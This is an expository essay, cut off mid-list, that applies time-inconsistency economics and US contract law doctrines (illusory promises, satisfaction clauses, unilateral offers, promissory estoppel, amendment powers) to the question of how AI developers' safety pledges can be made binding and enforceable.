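# How AI developers can bind themselves to outside parties, and what makes such commitments enforceable

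## What it means for a developer to be bound

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish promises about how they will handle the risks, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or holding it back until certain protections are ready. In most cases, the company writes the promise, decides what it means and can change it. Whether the promise constrains the company therefore depends largely on who else has a say in it and what happens if the company breaks it.

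A commitment is a statement that its maker will act in a particular way later, even if it would then prefer not to. The difficulty is getting a company to act against that later preference, since nobody needs to bind it to do what it will want to do anyway.

Many of the promises at issue sit in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply at which level of model capability. Companies began to publish them in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting deployment, that is, for keeping a model out of use. Stripped to its core, such a condition resembles this invented sentence, the sample pledge:

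> We will not deploy a model above capability level X until safeguards S are in place.

OpenAI's framework comes close to it. The company says there that it does not deploy models above a "High" capability threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized".

### Why a sincere promise may not last

Suppose a developer makes the sample pledge in January and means it. It has no model near level X, it expects to finish safeguards S by the summer, and the pledge improves its standing with customers and regulators without requiring it to give anything up yet. In June its newest model passes level X, but the safeguards are still three months away and a rival has announced a launch in two weeks. The developer may think the model is as dangerous as it would have thought in January, but waiting would now put it behind the rival, and it would rather launch.

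Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan that is best when someone makes it is no longer best, by that person's own judgment, when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott received the 2004 Nobel prize in economics partly for showing how this affects governments. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2004) summarised their finding that policymakers who cannot commit to a rule in advance will often fail to carry out the most desirable policy later. Econlib, an online economics library, gives the example of a government that resolves, in the interest of all its citizens, not to subsidise flood losses. Once a flood comes, the houses have already been built and their owners need help, so the government pays. People who expect the payment therefore build on the flood plain.

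That last step applies to AI developers too. Regulators and rivals who can foresee the developer's situation in June will discount the pledge in January, so even a developer that would have kept its word loses much of the benefit of giving it. The developer may therefore want a way to bind itself.

Competition makes the June problem worse, because a developer keeps much of the gain from speed but shares the danger with everyone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs competing for a commercial prize under a common risk of catastrophe. A lab that speeds up improves its own odds of winning but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's stake, and it counts only its own share of that added risk. In the paper's calibration, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that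 surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on the share of computing power that goes to research would stretch this to 69 months. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and fitted the strength of the contest to match it, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate how real companies behave. The mechanism matters for the developer in June because when one lab in the model holds back alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and its restraint adds much less safety than the same restraint by all three.

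Self-interest sometimes favours holding back a launch. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that both face a risk of disaster once their capabilities pass a slowly rising safety threshold. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed for ever is no longer an equilibrium (a pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone), and the firms can hold back without an outside enforcer. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can sustain itself. A developer that thought the danger in June was severe might therefore keep the pledge for its own sake. The pledge needs outside support when the developer thinks the danger is modest, or expects its rival to press ahead and sees little point in waiting alone.

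### Removing one's own options

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how binding oneself can help in bargaining. His paper *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes the tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000. Announcing this limit achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would still gain at $19,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, he would now gain less than $4,000 from the purchase and lose $5,000 on the bet. He no longer wants to pay more, and he can prove it by showing the seller the bet.

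Schelling also saw that the seller could undermine the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A contractual commitment holds only while the other party is unwilling to sell a release. This matters for AI because the party who holds the contract may not be the party at risk. If a developer made the sample pledge to a large customer, the customer might waive it in exchange for a discount, and the people whom the model endangers would have no say.

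Schelling went on to discuss promises, which need someone to whom the maker is answerable. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges, since a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. A quarter of a century later, Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, added that a legally binding promise requires an addressee. A promise to oneself has no legal force, because the recipient of a promise can release its maker, and here they are the same person. A safety framework that a developer addresses to the world at large and can revise whenever it likes somewhat resembles a promise to oneself, even though it is public.

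The usual image for self-binding comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he tells his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and ignore any orders he gives while the song lasts. The ropes hold because the crew controls them and cannot hear the song. An AI developer that wants to be held to its commitments needs an enforcer who is similarly removed from the temptation to break them, so investors who would profit from an early launch are poorly suited to the role.

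Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to tie him to the mast or the one now begging for release. The answer is easy in the story but harder when a developer asks in June to be released from its pledge. The developer may be asking because a rival is about to launch, which is the pressure the pledge was meant to withstand. Or its engineers may have found that safeguards S do not work and that a different protection does, in which case holding it to the original wording would make nobody safer. Schelling saw no reason to assume that enforceable promises are generally good, since people might bind themselves to ones they regret. A workable arrangement has to allow for new knowledge without yielding to commercial pressure, which is difficult because a developer under that pressure has a strong incentive to claim it has learned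 something new.

### From intention to legal duty

Developers make statements about their future conduct in several forms. An intention is a plan that the company may drop without breaking its word; xAI's framework, for instance, outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". A published policy states a rule for the company's own conduct, as OpenAI's framework does. A public pledge is a promise to an outside audience, such as the one sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce, normally because each side gives or promises something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. A developer would make a contract if it promised a hospital group, in return for subscription fees, not to deploy any model above level X without safeguards S. A legal duty, by contrast, applies whether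 or not the company agrees to it. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework.

How tightly a commitment binds a developer depends on more than its form. Senate Bill 53 requires a developer, under state law, to follow its framework, but the developer still writes the framework. A vague contract with a customer who never checks compliance may constrain a company less than a precise public pledge that journalists follow closely.

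### Five questions to ask of any promise

The label on a promise thus settles little, and it is more useful to ask:

1. Is the promise definite?
2. What discretion has the developer given up?
3. Who can change the terms?
4. Who can see a breach?
5. Who can enforce the promise, and at what cost to the developer?

The sample pledge is less definite than it looks. It does not specify whether "deploy" includes use by the company's own staff, or which test shows that a model is above level X. Schelling reports a case from 1950, when the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. Because the agency had not fixed the base figures, nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, so the announcement was not very convincing. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimized"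 has a similar problem, since it includes no measure of sufficiency. Schelling's advice about threats was to leave as little room as possible for judgment when the time comes to act. The advice also applies to promises, because there too the party that has to act may by then be looking for a way out.

A promise can be definite and still leave its maker discretion, the freedom to decide whether, when and how to perform. If the sample pledge ended with "until our chief executive has approved the launch", anyone could tell whether the condition had been met, but the company would have given up almost nothing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which rates several AI governance arrangements against common criteria, finds that the labs design their own commitments, define the risks those commitments address and select the evaluation criteria. Each of these choices leaves discretion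 with the developer.

A developer can also avoid a commitment by amending it. All twelve policies in METR's survey provide for updates, which is reasonable because knowledge of the risks is still developing. But the labs revise their commitments unilaterally, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* also notes, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. If its power to amend is unrestricted, the developer in June doesn't need to break the sample pledge. It can raise level X on Monday and launch on Tuesday without violating its published policy on either day. Requiring six months' notice before changes take effect would prevent this, but it would also delay changes that made the policy safer.

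Outsiders can see a launch, but they cannot easily see the internal test results that put the model above or below level X, or find out whether the safeguards work. Schelling observed that when nobody can watch performance directly, the parties may have to base their agreement on something they can observe, as when a firm pays a salesman by sales because it cannot measure effort. The sample pledge could likewise require a signed report from an outside tester, dated before the launch. A developer might then satisfy the requirement with a shallow test, which is the usual weakness of such substitutes. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint between rival firms is also harder to sustain when they can hide their internal capabilities until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds.

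Enforcement requires a person or body with the right to act on a breach, and a consequence that matters to the developer. In a contract, the counterparty, to whom the developer made the promise, can sue if the developer breaks it. The remedy is what a court or the contract then gives the counterparty: money, an order to perform, or forfeiture of a deposit. If the remedy costs the developer $50 million and breaking the promise by launching early is worth $500 million, the developer may treat the remedy as a fee and launch anyway.

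The prospect of losing its reputation can partly bind a developer without a court. Schelling called the pledge of one's reputation a potent means of commitment and sometimes the only one, provided that the audience learns both what the party promised and what it did. A company with enough public trust to lose has a reason to keep its word, so *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes too far in claiming as a general rule that even a willing company cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without external enforcement. It is unclear how often the risk of losing trust is enough to make a company keep its word, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds only limited evidence on the long-term effectiveness of the safety measures that developers have adopted voluntarily.

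### Seeing a breach and acting on it

An arrangement can provide verification without enforcement, or the reverse. A verifier is an outsider who checks whether a developer is keeping a commitment, with or without a right to enforce it.

A little arithmetic shows why both matter. Let *G* be what the developer gains by launching before the safeguards are ready, *L* what it loses if somebody catches the breach and acts on it, and *p* the probability that this happens. A developer that looked only at money would keep the sample pledge when

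*p* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose the early launch is worth $300 million and the contract sets a penalty of $1 billion. If the counterparty has a one-in-five chance of discovering and proving the breach, the expected loss is $200 million and the developer launches. A verifier who raised the chance to one in two would raise the expected loss to $500 million, and the developer would wait. Without a penalty, the expected loss is zero even with perfect monitoring. Companies do not decide by this formula alone, and some of their staff would refuse to break the pledge however large the gain. But the formula shows that deterrence depends on both the size of the penalty and the chance of detection.

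An embedded evaluator is a verifier whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. They might watch engineers prepare a launch without safeguards S and have no right to stop it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, has a similar gap because it provides for audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties. The hospital group could sue over a breach of its contract, but it sees only the finished product and might learn of the missing safeguards from a leak or an accident, if at all. Its contract could combine verification with enforcement by giving an outside verifier access to the developer's test results and making the developer liable to pay the group if the verifier reports that the developer released a model above level X without those safeguards.

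## Contract law: a promise must give up some discretion

A court could enforce the hospital group's contract only if the developer's words in it amounted to a promise. Under an old test in contract law, words are a promise only if the speaker gives up some freedom to choose differently later. Some common wordings of safety pledges would fail this test.

The usual starting point in the United States is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the rules that American courts have developed. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote it, and courts often follow it, though they are not required to. Section 2 (reprinted in Davis 2017, *Contracts in United States Common Law*) defines a promise as an expression of intention to act or not to act in a specified way, made so as to "justify a promisee in understanding that a commitment has been made".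 The promisee is the person to whom the promise is addressed.

This definition depends on what the listener may reasonably understand, so what the speaker privately thought matters little. Davis includes a casebook example in which a man signs a document to buy a condominium and later explains, truthfully, that he thought he was only reserving it. Courts that go by outward conduct, as American courts generally do, would hold him to the purchase. They would likewise hold a developer to a firmly worded clause that its executives privately regarded as an aspiration. But a developer that meant to keep its word would owe nothing if its language left it free to do otherwise.

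### Words that leave every option open

An illusory promise has the form of a promise but leaves performance entirely to the speaker's choice. A comment in the first Restatement, quoted in *Andreoli v. Brown*, calls such a statement "in fact no promise". The second Restatement keeps the rule in its comments on sections 2 and 77.

Open Casebook's *Illusory Promises* illustrates this requirement with the sale of a car. "Give me $500 and I'll sell you my car" is a valid offer, but a seller who adds "if I feel like it" shows no intention to be bound. A promise to sell "if I mow the lawn tomorrow" is probably illusory too, because the seller decides whether to mow. An offer to sell "if it rains tomorrow" is real, since the seller does not control the weather.

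The reasoning behind the rule has four steps:

1. To make a promise is to limit what one may do later.
2. Words that leave the speaker free to do anything limit nothing, so they are not a promise.
3. Where two sides exchange promises, each promise is enforceable only because the other side gave a real one in return.
4. Words that limit nothing therefore cannot be consideration for what the other side promises.

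In *Hamer v Sidway* (1891), New York's highest court held that giving up a legal freedom can be consideration for a promise. An uncle had promised his nephew $5,000 if the nephew gave up drinking, tobacco, swearing and playing cards or billiards for money until he was twenty-one. The nephew did so, but the uncle's executor refused to pay, arguing that abstinence had only done the nephew good. Judge Parker thought this irrelevant. His opinion, reprinted in Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts*, relied on the English jurist Frederick Pollock, for whom the important part of consideration was that a party abandons a legal right or "limits his legal freedom of action in the future". The nephew had done this by giving up tobacco, which he had a legal right to use.

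A speaker may keep some choice and still make a promise. Under section 77, words that reserve a choice between several courses count as consideration if each course would have counted by itself, or if there is a substantial possibility that events will eliminate the courses that would not have counted. A developer that promised a customer "either to delay the launch by three months or to give you a full refund" would be bound, because either course would count by itself. It would not be bound by a promise "either to delay the launch or to proceed as we see fit." The treatise writer Samuel Williston adds in *Offers And Agreements Where The Promisor Retains An Option* that when a speaker breaks a promise of alternatives, the court measures damages by the least valuable one. A developer could therefore make a valid promise that was worth little by including a cheap alternative.

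### The creditor who would wait until he wanted his money

The classic illustration is a New York case of 1895. A man whose debt was overdue gave his creditor a promissory note payable on demand, and his wife endorsed it, which made her liable for the debt too. In return, the creditor promised not to pass the note on or put it in a bank for collection. He testified that he had said, "I will hold it until such time as I want my money." He held it for about two years, then sued the wife for payment.

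In *Strong v. Sheffield*, Judge Andrews held that a wife who had endorsed her husband's note owed the creditor nothing. The creditor had promised to wait only until he wanted his money, so he could have sued the day he received the note without breaking his word. He had therefore given nothing in exchange for her endorsement. He did wait two years, but courts look for consideration in what the agreement required, so waiting voluntarily did not count.

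The same reasoning applies to a developer with a good record. Suppose it holds back two models in two years under a policy it was always free to drop. Outsiders may reasonably trust it more, but its past restraint does not oblige it to hold back a third.

Andrews also said that the creditor could have succeeded by agreeing to wait for a fixed period. Even without a promise from him, a request to wait would have been enough if he had then waited for a reasonable time because of the wife's undertaking. Where an agreement to wait mentions no period, courts read in a reasonable one, but this creditor had expressly made the period depend on his own wishes. For the other side, silence in a contract is therefore sometimes safer than an explicit reservation of freedom, because a judge can fill a gap more easily than strike out a sentence.

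Because the creditor's promise was illusory, the wife was not bound by her own promise, but she also could not have forced the creditor to wait. Similarly, if an illusory safety clause were the only thing an AI developer gave a customer, the customer could walk away from the deal but could not hold the developer to safeguards. In an ordinary subscription, the developer also supplies its model, which is enough consideration to make the contract valid, but the safety clause would still require nothing of the developer.

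### How courts supply a missing limit

Judges do not always read open-ended wording literally. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon, a fashion designer, gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to place her endorsements and market her designs for at least a year, in return for half of the profits. When she endorsed other goods without his knowledge, he sued. She replied that they had no contract because he had never promised to do anything. He had agreed only to share the profits of any deals he made, and he might have made none.

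Cardozo (1917), in *Wood v. Duff-Gordon*, accepted that Wood had not expressly promised to make an effort, but held that the agreement implied a promise to use reasonable efforts. Lady Duff-Gordon had given up selling in her own market for a year, and her only payment was half of what Wood's work brought in, so she would get nothing unless he worked. Wood had also agreed to account to her every month and to take out the patents and copyrights he thought necessary, which made sense only if he had some duties. Three of the seven judges dissented.

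Cardozo's argument depended on how much Lady Duff-Gordon had handed over. A hospital group could use it if, for example, it had agreed to buy AI systems from one developer for five years under a contract that mentioned the developer's "safety programme" but did not require the developer to run one. The group would be dependent on the developer, so a court might infer a duty to make reasonable efforts at safety. A subscriber who receives a working product and can cancel next month would have a weaker case, because that bargain makes commercial sense without the implied promise.

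The Supreme Court of California considered a different kind of open wording when a land sale fell through. Peter Mattei, a property developer, agreed to pay $57,500 for a plot next to the site of his planned shopping centre. He put down $1,000 and had 120 days to complete the purchase, which was subject to his agents' "obtaining leases satisfactory to the purchaser". The seller withdrew before the 120 days ended. She argued that Mattei could call any lease unsatisfactory, so he had promised nothing and she was not bound either. The trial court agreed with her.

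Spence (1958), in *Mattei v. Hopper*, reversed that judgment, with one justice dissenting. He sorted "satisfaction" clauses into two groups. If the clause concerns commercial value or quality, operative fitness or mechanical utility, a court asks whether a reasonable person would have been satisfied. If it concerns taste or judgment, the court asks only whether the party's dissatisfaction was honest. Spence put leases in the second group because too many things bear on whether a lease is satisfactory to apply the reasonable-person test, including its length, the rent, and the tenant's finances and type of business. Mattei's duty to judge the leases honestly was enough to make his promise real. Spence also disapproved of language in two earlier California opinions suggesting that a buyer's right of approval left him with unrestricted discretion unless there was some objective standard.

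Drawing on Williston, Spence reasoned that people generally understand such a clause to call for an honest judgment, so the duty to judge honestly is part of what the parties agreed. This answers the objection that the reasoning is circular because the contract depends on the buyer's duty and the duty depends on the contract. Section 205 of the Restatement is broader and requires each party to every contract to perform and enforce it in good faith. Because the section applies only where there is a contract, it can govern how a developer uses a choice that a contract leaves to it, but it gives no rights to someone who has merely read the company's policy.

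### Three drafts of the sample pledge

Suppose the developer offers to put the sample pledge into its contract with the hospital group. Its lawyers produce three versions.

> (a) We intend not to deploy a model above capability level X until safeguards S are in place, and we may change this at any time.

Draft (a) leaves the developer with all of its discretion, because it states only an intention and reserves the right to drop it. The developer is in the same position as the creditor who would wait until he wanted his money. No conduct would count as a breach, so a court would have nothing to review. The court would also struggle to imply a limit when the parties had expressly agreed that there was none. The hospital group could still claim deception, though not breach, if the developer did not hold the intention when it signed.

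> (b) We will not deploy a model above capability level X unless we judge its safeguards adequate.

Draft (b) would probably count as a promise under *Mattei v. Hopper*, although it looks almost as loose because the developer judges its own safeguards. The developer gives up the right to deploy a model whose safeguards it believes are inadequate, and a court can examine whether it holds the belief it claims.

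The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of promising helps explain what has changed. For Raz, a promise gives its maker a reason to do the promised thing and also a reason to disregard certain considerations that would otherwise count against it. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday is not supposed to reconsider that morning because they would rather stay in bed. Draft (a) excludes no considerations in this way, whereas Draft (b) excludes the rival's launch date as a reason to deploy but leaves the developer free to act on whatever it learns about the safeguards. Draft (b) therefore partly separates new knowledge from commercial pressure, though the developer has to maintain that separation in its own reasoning.

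How closely a court would examine the developer's decision depends on which of Spence's two standards it applied. Suppose tests in June show that the safeguards stop 60 per cent of attempts to extract dangerous instructions. The safety team advises waiting, but the chief executive records a judgment that the safeguards are adequate. If his memo gives the rival's launch as the reason, the developer has a problem under either standard, because he has not judged the safeguards at all. If he sincerely thinks that 60 per cent is good enough, the developer would win under the honesty standard, but could still lose under the reasonable-person standard if expert witnesses persuaded the court that no sensible developer would have agreed with him.

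The parties could disagree about the standard. The hospital group could say that whether a filter blocks dangerous requests is a matter of operative fitness, like whether a boiler heats a building. The developer could reply that adequacy depends on who might attack the system, how much harm they could do and what other protections exist, which makes it more like the leases. The words "we judge" favour the developer. If a contract instead used OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimized", a court would also have to decide whose judgment counts, because the phrase doesn't specify that. The parties could avoid the dispute by writing "unless a reasonable developer would judge" or by specifying a test score.

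The hospital group would need the test results and the memo to prove its case even under the stricter standard. It would have to show dishonesty under the looser one, and people under commercial pressure can sincerely convince themselves of many things.

> (c) We will not deploy a model above capability level X until verifier V certifies that safeguards S are in place.

Draft (c) gives the decision to V. If V is independent, this resembles a promise to sell the car if it rains. The developer gains nothing by refusing to let V in, because it may not deploy without a certificate. A court's task is also much easier, because the judge can compare the date of the certificate with the date of the launch instead of assessing the safeguards.

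The developer still has some discretion. If it runs the tests that place a model above or below level X, it can influence whether the clause applies. If it can dismiss V and appoint a friendlier verifier, its control over the certificate becomes more like the seller's control over his lawnmower. And if it hides bad results from V, the certificate will be unreliable. The duty of good faith would give the hospital group a strong argument that the developer cannot rely on a certificate obtained that way, but the group would first have to discover the concealment.

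Draft (c) is less flexible than draft (b) because V can certify only S. If a different protection turns out to work better, the developer must still wait for S or ask the hospital group to release it from the promise. The contract could allow more flexibility by letting V approve any protection that V finds at least as effective as S.

Contract law thus sets a low threshold for what counts as a promise. Both (b) and (c) meet it, though a hospital group that cared about the safeguards would much prefer (c).

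### Why publishing the pledge probably doesn't create a contract

Suppose there is no hospital group, and the developer only posts draft (c) on its website under the heading "Our safety framework". The wording still gives up discretion, but two other elements of a contract are probably missing.

One obstacle to enforcing a promise on a developer's website is that it has no specific promisee, because the website addresses everybody. However, courts have sometimes enforced promises to the public.

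The more serious problem is the lack of an exchange. Under section 71 of the Restatement, which Verkerke reprints, a return promise or an act is consideration only if the person making the promise seeks it in exchange and the other side gives it in exchange. The developer asks nothing of the people who read its web page. Verkerke quotes the legal scholar Stanley Henderson on why courts treat promises made without an exchange as the least worthy of enforcement. People may make them without the care that a bargain encourages, and they are less likely to serve a useful economic purpose. The concern about care applies poorly to a safety framework that a company's lawyers have reviewed line by line, but the rule does not depend on how carefully the company drafted its promise.

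A developer hopes to gain something by publishing a safety framework, such as regulators' trust or an easier time recruiting researchers. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes distinguished such motives from consideration in a passage that Verkerke also includes. A painter may accept a $500 commission mainly for fame, but the consideration is still the $500, because the terms of the deal present it as the price. For the same reason, a developer's desire for the public's trust would not by itself make that trust the price of a safety framework.

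A developer also cannot easily fix the problem by stating that it has received something in return. In *Dougherty v. Salt*, a 1919 New York case included in Open Casebook's *Grounds for Enforcing Promises*, a woman gave her eight-year-old nephew a note promising him $3,000. The printed form contained the words "value received", but the boy's own guardian testified that the aunt had signed it out of affection. The court held that the note was a gift, not a bargain, despite the printed words. In *Hamer v Sidway*, by contrast, the uncle had asked his nephew for something in return.

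Even if a developer and a customer make a bargain, the developer's promise may not count as consideration. Parker's opinion in *Hamer v Sidway* repeats an older rule that doing what the law already requires of a person cannot be consideration for a new contract. If Senate Bill 53 already obliged a company to follow its framework, and the company offered a customer only a promise to do so, the customer's lawyers could argue that their client had received nothing new for its money. A promise that went beyond the framework, or that came with a product, would avoid the argument.

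Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI raised these questions about a real AI company. Musk, who had given the organisation start-up funding, claimed that it had abandoned the social mission its founders had agreed on. Tallarita, writing in 2024 shortly after Musk sued, thought it "not at all clear" that the so-called founding agreement was a contract. Even if it was, the commitment to develop advanced AI "for the public benefit when applicable" left the board to decide when it was applicable. The phrase resembles draft (b) without the words "we judge". Musk was also in a stronger position than most readers of a safety framework, since he could at least point to his funding and his correspondence with the founders.

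Tallarita doubts that better drafting would solve the problem. No contract can specify which chief executive a board should hire, when to fire her, or how to balance business against social needs in unforeseen circumstances, and he thinks a company bound by too many fixed rules could not compete. His argument is persuasive about a general mission but less so about a narrow pledge such as draft (c), which forbids one act until one event has happened and leaves the rest of the company's business to its directors.

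### A public promise that people accept by acting

The best-known example of a promise to the public that became a contract comes from English law. In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its device three times a day for two weeks. The advertisement added that the company had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill bought a smoke ball, used it as directed and caught influenza. The Court of Appeal made the company pay in *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893). The judges treated the advertisement as an offer that anyone could accept by doing what it asked. They relied on the deposit in rejecting the company's defence that nobody should have taken the offer seriously.

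The Supreme Court of Iowa enforced a similar promise in 1940, in a case that Verkerke reprints. A cinema held a weekly "bank night", at which it drew a name from a register and gave that person three minutes to claim a prize. One evening in December 1938, when the prize was $275, an employee came outside and told Mrs St. Peter that her name had been called. Inside, the manager said that it was her husband's name, and then that her husband was one second too late. The cinema argued that it had received no consideration, though the couple had been waiting outside that evening. The ruling suggests that the requested act can be very slight.

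These cases show that a developer could bind itself to strangers, but a typical safety framework lacks the features that made those promises binding. Section 24 of the Restatement defines an offer as a show of willingness to bargain that invites another person's assent and allows that assent to conclude the deal. The smoke ball advertisement specified what readers had to do and what they would get. A safety framework describes what the company plans to do, and nothing a reader does would conclude a deal. A customer who subscribes after reading the framework has paid for access to a model, and would need to show that the developer also offered the pledge in return for the subscription.

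Under section 33, the terms must also be certain enough for a court to decide whether a breach has occurred and what remedy to grant. Carlill's claim was for £100, but a safety framework normally names no sum, and it is hard to say what one reader among millions has lost when a company deploys a model too early. The developer can also state that the framework creates no legal obligations, and under section 21 such a statement may prevent a contract from forming.

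A developer could make a binding public offer by writing: "If you subscribe for twelve months, and during that time we deploy a model above level X without V's certificate, we will pay you $10,000." The offer specifies what subscribers must do to accept it and the sum a court would award. With a thousand subscribers, the developer would have $10 million at stake. It could withdraw the offer from people who had not yet responded, but under section 45 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, it would have to keep the offer open for existing subscribers to finish their twelve months.

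### Reliance without a bargain

Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a promise even if the person who relied on it gave nothing in return. Section 90 of the Restatement allows this if the speaker should reasonably have expected the promise to lead someone to act or hold back, it did so, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. The case for enforcement is strongest when the person who relied on the promise would otherwise be worse off "than if no promise had ever been made", as a passage in Open Casebook's *Grounds for Enforcement* puts it.

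Suppose the hospital group has no safety clause in its contract but reads draft (c) on the developer's website. Because of that pledge, the group spends $2 million connecting the developer's system to its patient records and turns down a rival supplier. The developer then deploys a new model without V's certificate, and the hospitals' insurers make them disconnect the system. The group can point to a definite promise, an expense and a loss. If the developer's sales staff had sent the group the pledge and discussed it in meetings, the group would also have good evidence that the developer expected it to rely on the pledge.

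Draft (a) would give the group a much weaker basis for a claim. Section 90 requires a promise, and words that leave everything to the speaker's discretion are not a promise. Reliance is also harder to call reasonable when the document includes a warning that the policy may change at any time. Metzger and Phillips, writing in the Southwestern Law Journal, found that courts had sometimes used promissory estoppel to protect people who relied on indefinite promises, and that the second Restatement approved of this, but they described such cases as controversial and relatively rare.

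Courts have been most willing to protect reliance that follows a familiar commercial pattern. Under section 87, a person who makes an offer may have to keep it open if he should have expected the other side to rely on it substantially before accepting. Davis explains that this rule grew out of construction, where a general contractor uses a subcontractor's price to calculate its own bid and would lose money if the subcontractor then withdrew. He adds that the rule remains centred on construction despite efforts to extend it. The contractor can show exactly which figure it relied on and when, but few readers of a safety framework could show their reliance so precisely.

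The people the pledge is supposed to protect would have the most trouble enforcing it. If a model above level X helped someone attack a city's water supply, most residents would never have read the developer's framework or relied on it. The hospital group, which did rely on it, might recover its $2 million. But section 90 lets a court limit the remedy as justice requires, and a judge who thought repayment was enough could leave the model in use.

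## When the maker of a promise can amend it

Draft (c) protects the hospital group only while its wording stays the same, and the developer's lawyers may want the contract to give the company a right to change the clause later. That right, together with any conditions on using it, is an amendment power. The most useful rulings on amendment powers come from disputes over arbitration clauses and employee handbooks, where a company also wrote the rules, issued them to many people on the same terms and later wanted to change them.

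### Arbitration clauses in Texas

Arbitration is a private hearing that replaces a court case. An employer that asks its staff to give up the right to sue usually promises to arbitrate its own disputes with them too. If that promise is illusory, the employees have received nothing in return, so judges look closely at any power the employer has to withdraw it.

In January 2005, 24 Hour Fitness issued a handbook that required employees to take all employment disputes to arbitration and barred them from suing as a group. John Carey, a sales representative, signed a form accepting these terms. The same form gave the company "the right to revise, delete, and add to the employee handbook" by official written notice. After leaving, Carey brought a class action over unpaid overtime, and the company asked the court to send him to arbitration.

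In *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2012), the Fifth Circuit applied Texas law and ruled against the company. Judge Prado asked whether the company could retroactively take arbitration away from an employee who had already requested it. Nothing in the handbook prevented the company from deleting the arbitration clause and applying the deletion to a pending dispute if it preferred its chances in court. The company's promise to arbitrate was therefore illusory, so Carey was not bound by his own agreement to arbitrate.

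24 Hour Fitness argued that a handbook with no mention of retroactive changes should not be read as allowing them. Prado followed earlier cases that had read such silence as allowing them. The company also pointed out that a change could bind employees only if they received notice of it and accepted it by staying in the job. Prado agreed that both steps were necessary but thought them insufficient. He reasoned that an employer who gave ten days' notice could still arguably escape claims already in progress unless a provision excluded those claims from the change.

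Halliburton's arbitration programme had such a provision. The company wrote to its employees in November 1997 that anyone who kept working after 1 January 1998 would be accepting the programme. James Myers, who had worked for a Halliburton subsidiary for about thirty years, stayed on. The company demoted him from welding foreman later that year, and he sued for race and age discrimination. He argued that the programme did not bind him because Halliburton could modify or discontinue it.

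The Supreme Court of Texas rejected this argument in *In re Halliburton* (2002) because the company had limited its own power to amend or end the programme. No amendment could apply to a dispute that Halliburton already knew about. Termination took effect only after ten days' notice and did not affect disputes that had already arisen.

Later courts have disagreed about how much of this protection a promise needs. In a 2016 Texas appeal, the employer HSC had a policy that applied revisions "only to those claims based upon actions or events" after the revision (Justia, 2016) and required thirty days' notice before HSC ended it. According to the dissent (Court of Civil Appeals of Texas, 2016), the majority still found the agreement illusory because HSC did not have to give advance notice of a modification. That seems stricter than *Halliburton*, where the ten-day period applied to ending the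 programme, not to amending it. Prado noted that Louisiana law may be more lenient than Texas law and accept notice alone.

Where the promise is written also matters. In one of the cases Prado relied on, a company called Ignite could escape arbitration just by posting new terms online, according to Disputing, a blog on arbitration law. Disputing also reports that when a Texas employer had put its arbitration promise in a stand-alone contract, the state's supreme court held that the power to amend the personnel manual did not extend to that contract. A hospital group should therefore have draft (c) copied into its contract. If the contract instead required the developer to follow "our safety framework, as updated from time to time", the developer could change the group's rights by editing a web page.

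### Employee handbooks in California and Illinois

In the arbitration cases, courts decided whether to release an employee from a bargain. A hospital group would instead want a court to hold the company to a promise it has since withdrawn. Employees have asked courts for this when an employer promised them job security and then withdrew the promise.

In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that if it eliminated their jobs, it would retrain them and move them to other management posts. It said it would keep this policy "so long as there is no change that will materially affect" its business plan. An explanatory note assured managers that the phrase was not meant as an "easy out". In January 1990 the company warned that the policy might not last, and in October 1991 it announced that the policy would end on 1 April 1992 because it needed more flexibility to compete. When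 former managers sued, Pacific Bell claimed a right to end the policy whether or not the stated change in its business had occurred, and chose not to argue that it had.

By four votes to three, the California Supreme Court's *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) accepted that claim. Justice Chin treated the policy as a contract in which only the employer had made a promise, which the managers had accepted by continuing to work. An employer could end such a contract, if it had no definite duration, on three conditions:

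- The policy had been in force for a reasonable time.
- The employer gave reasonable notice.
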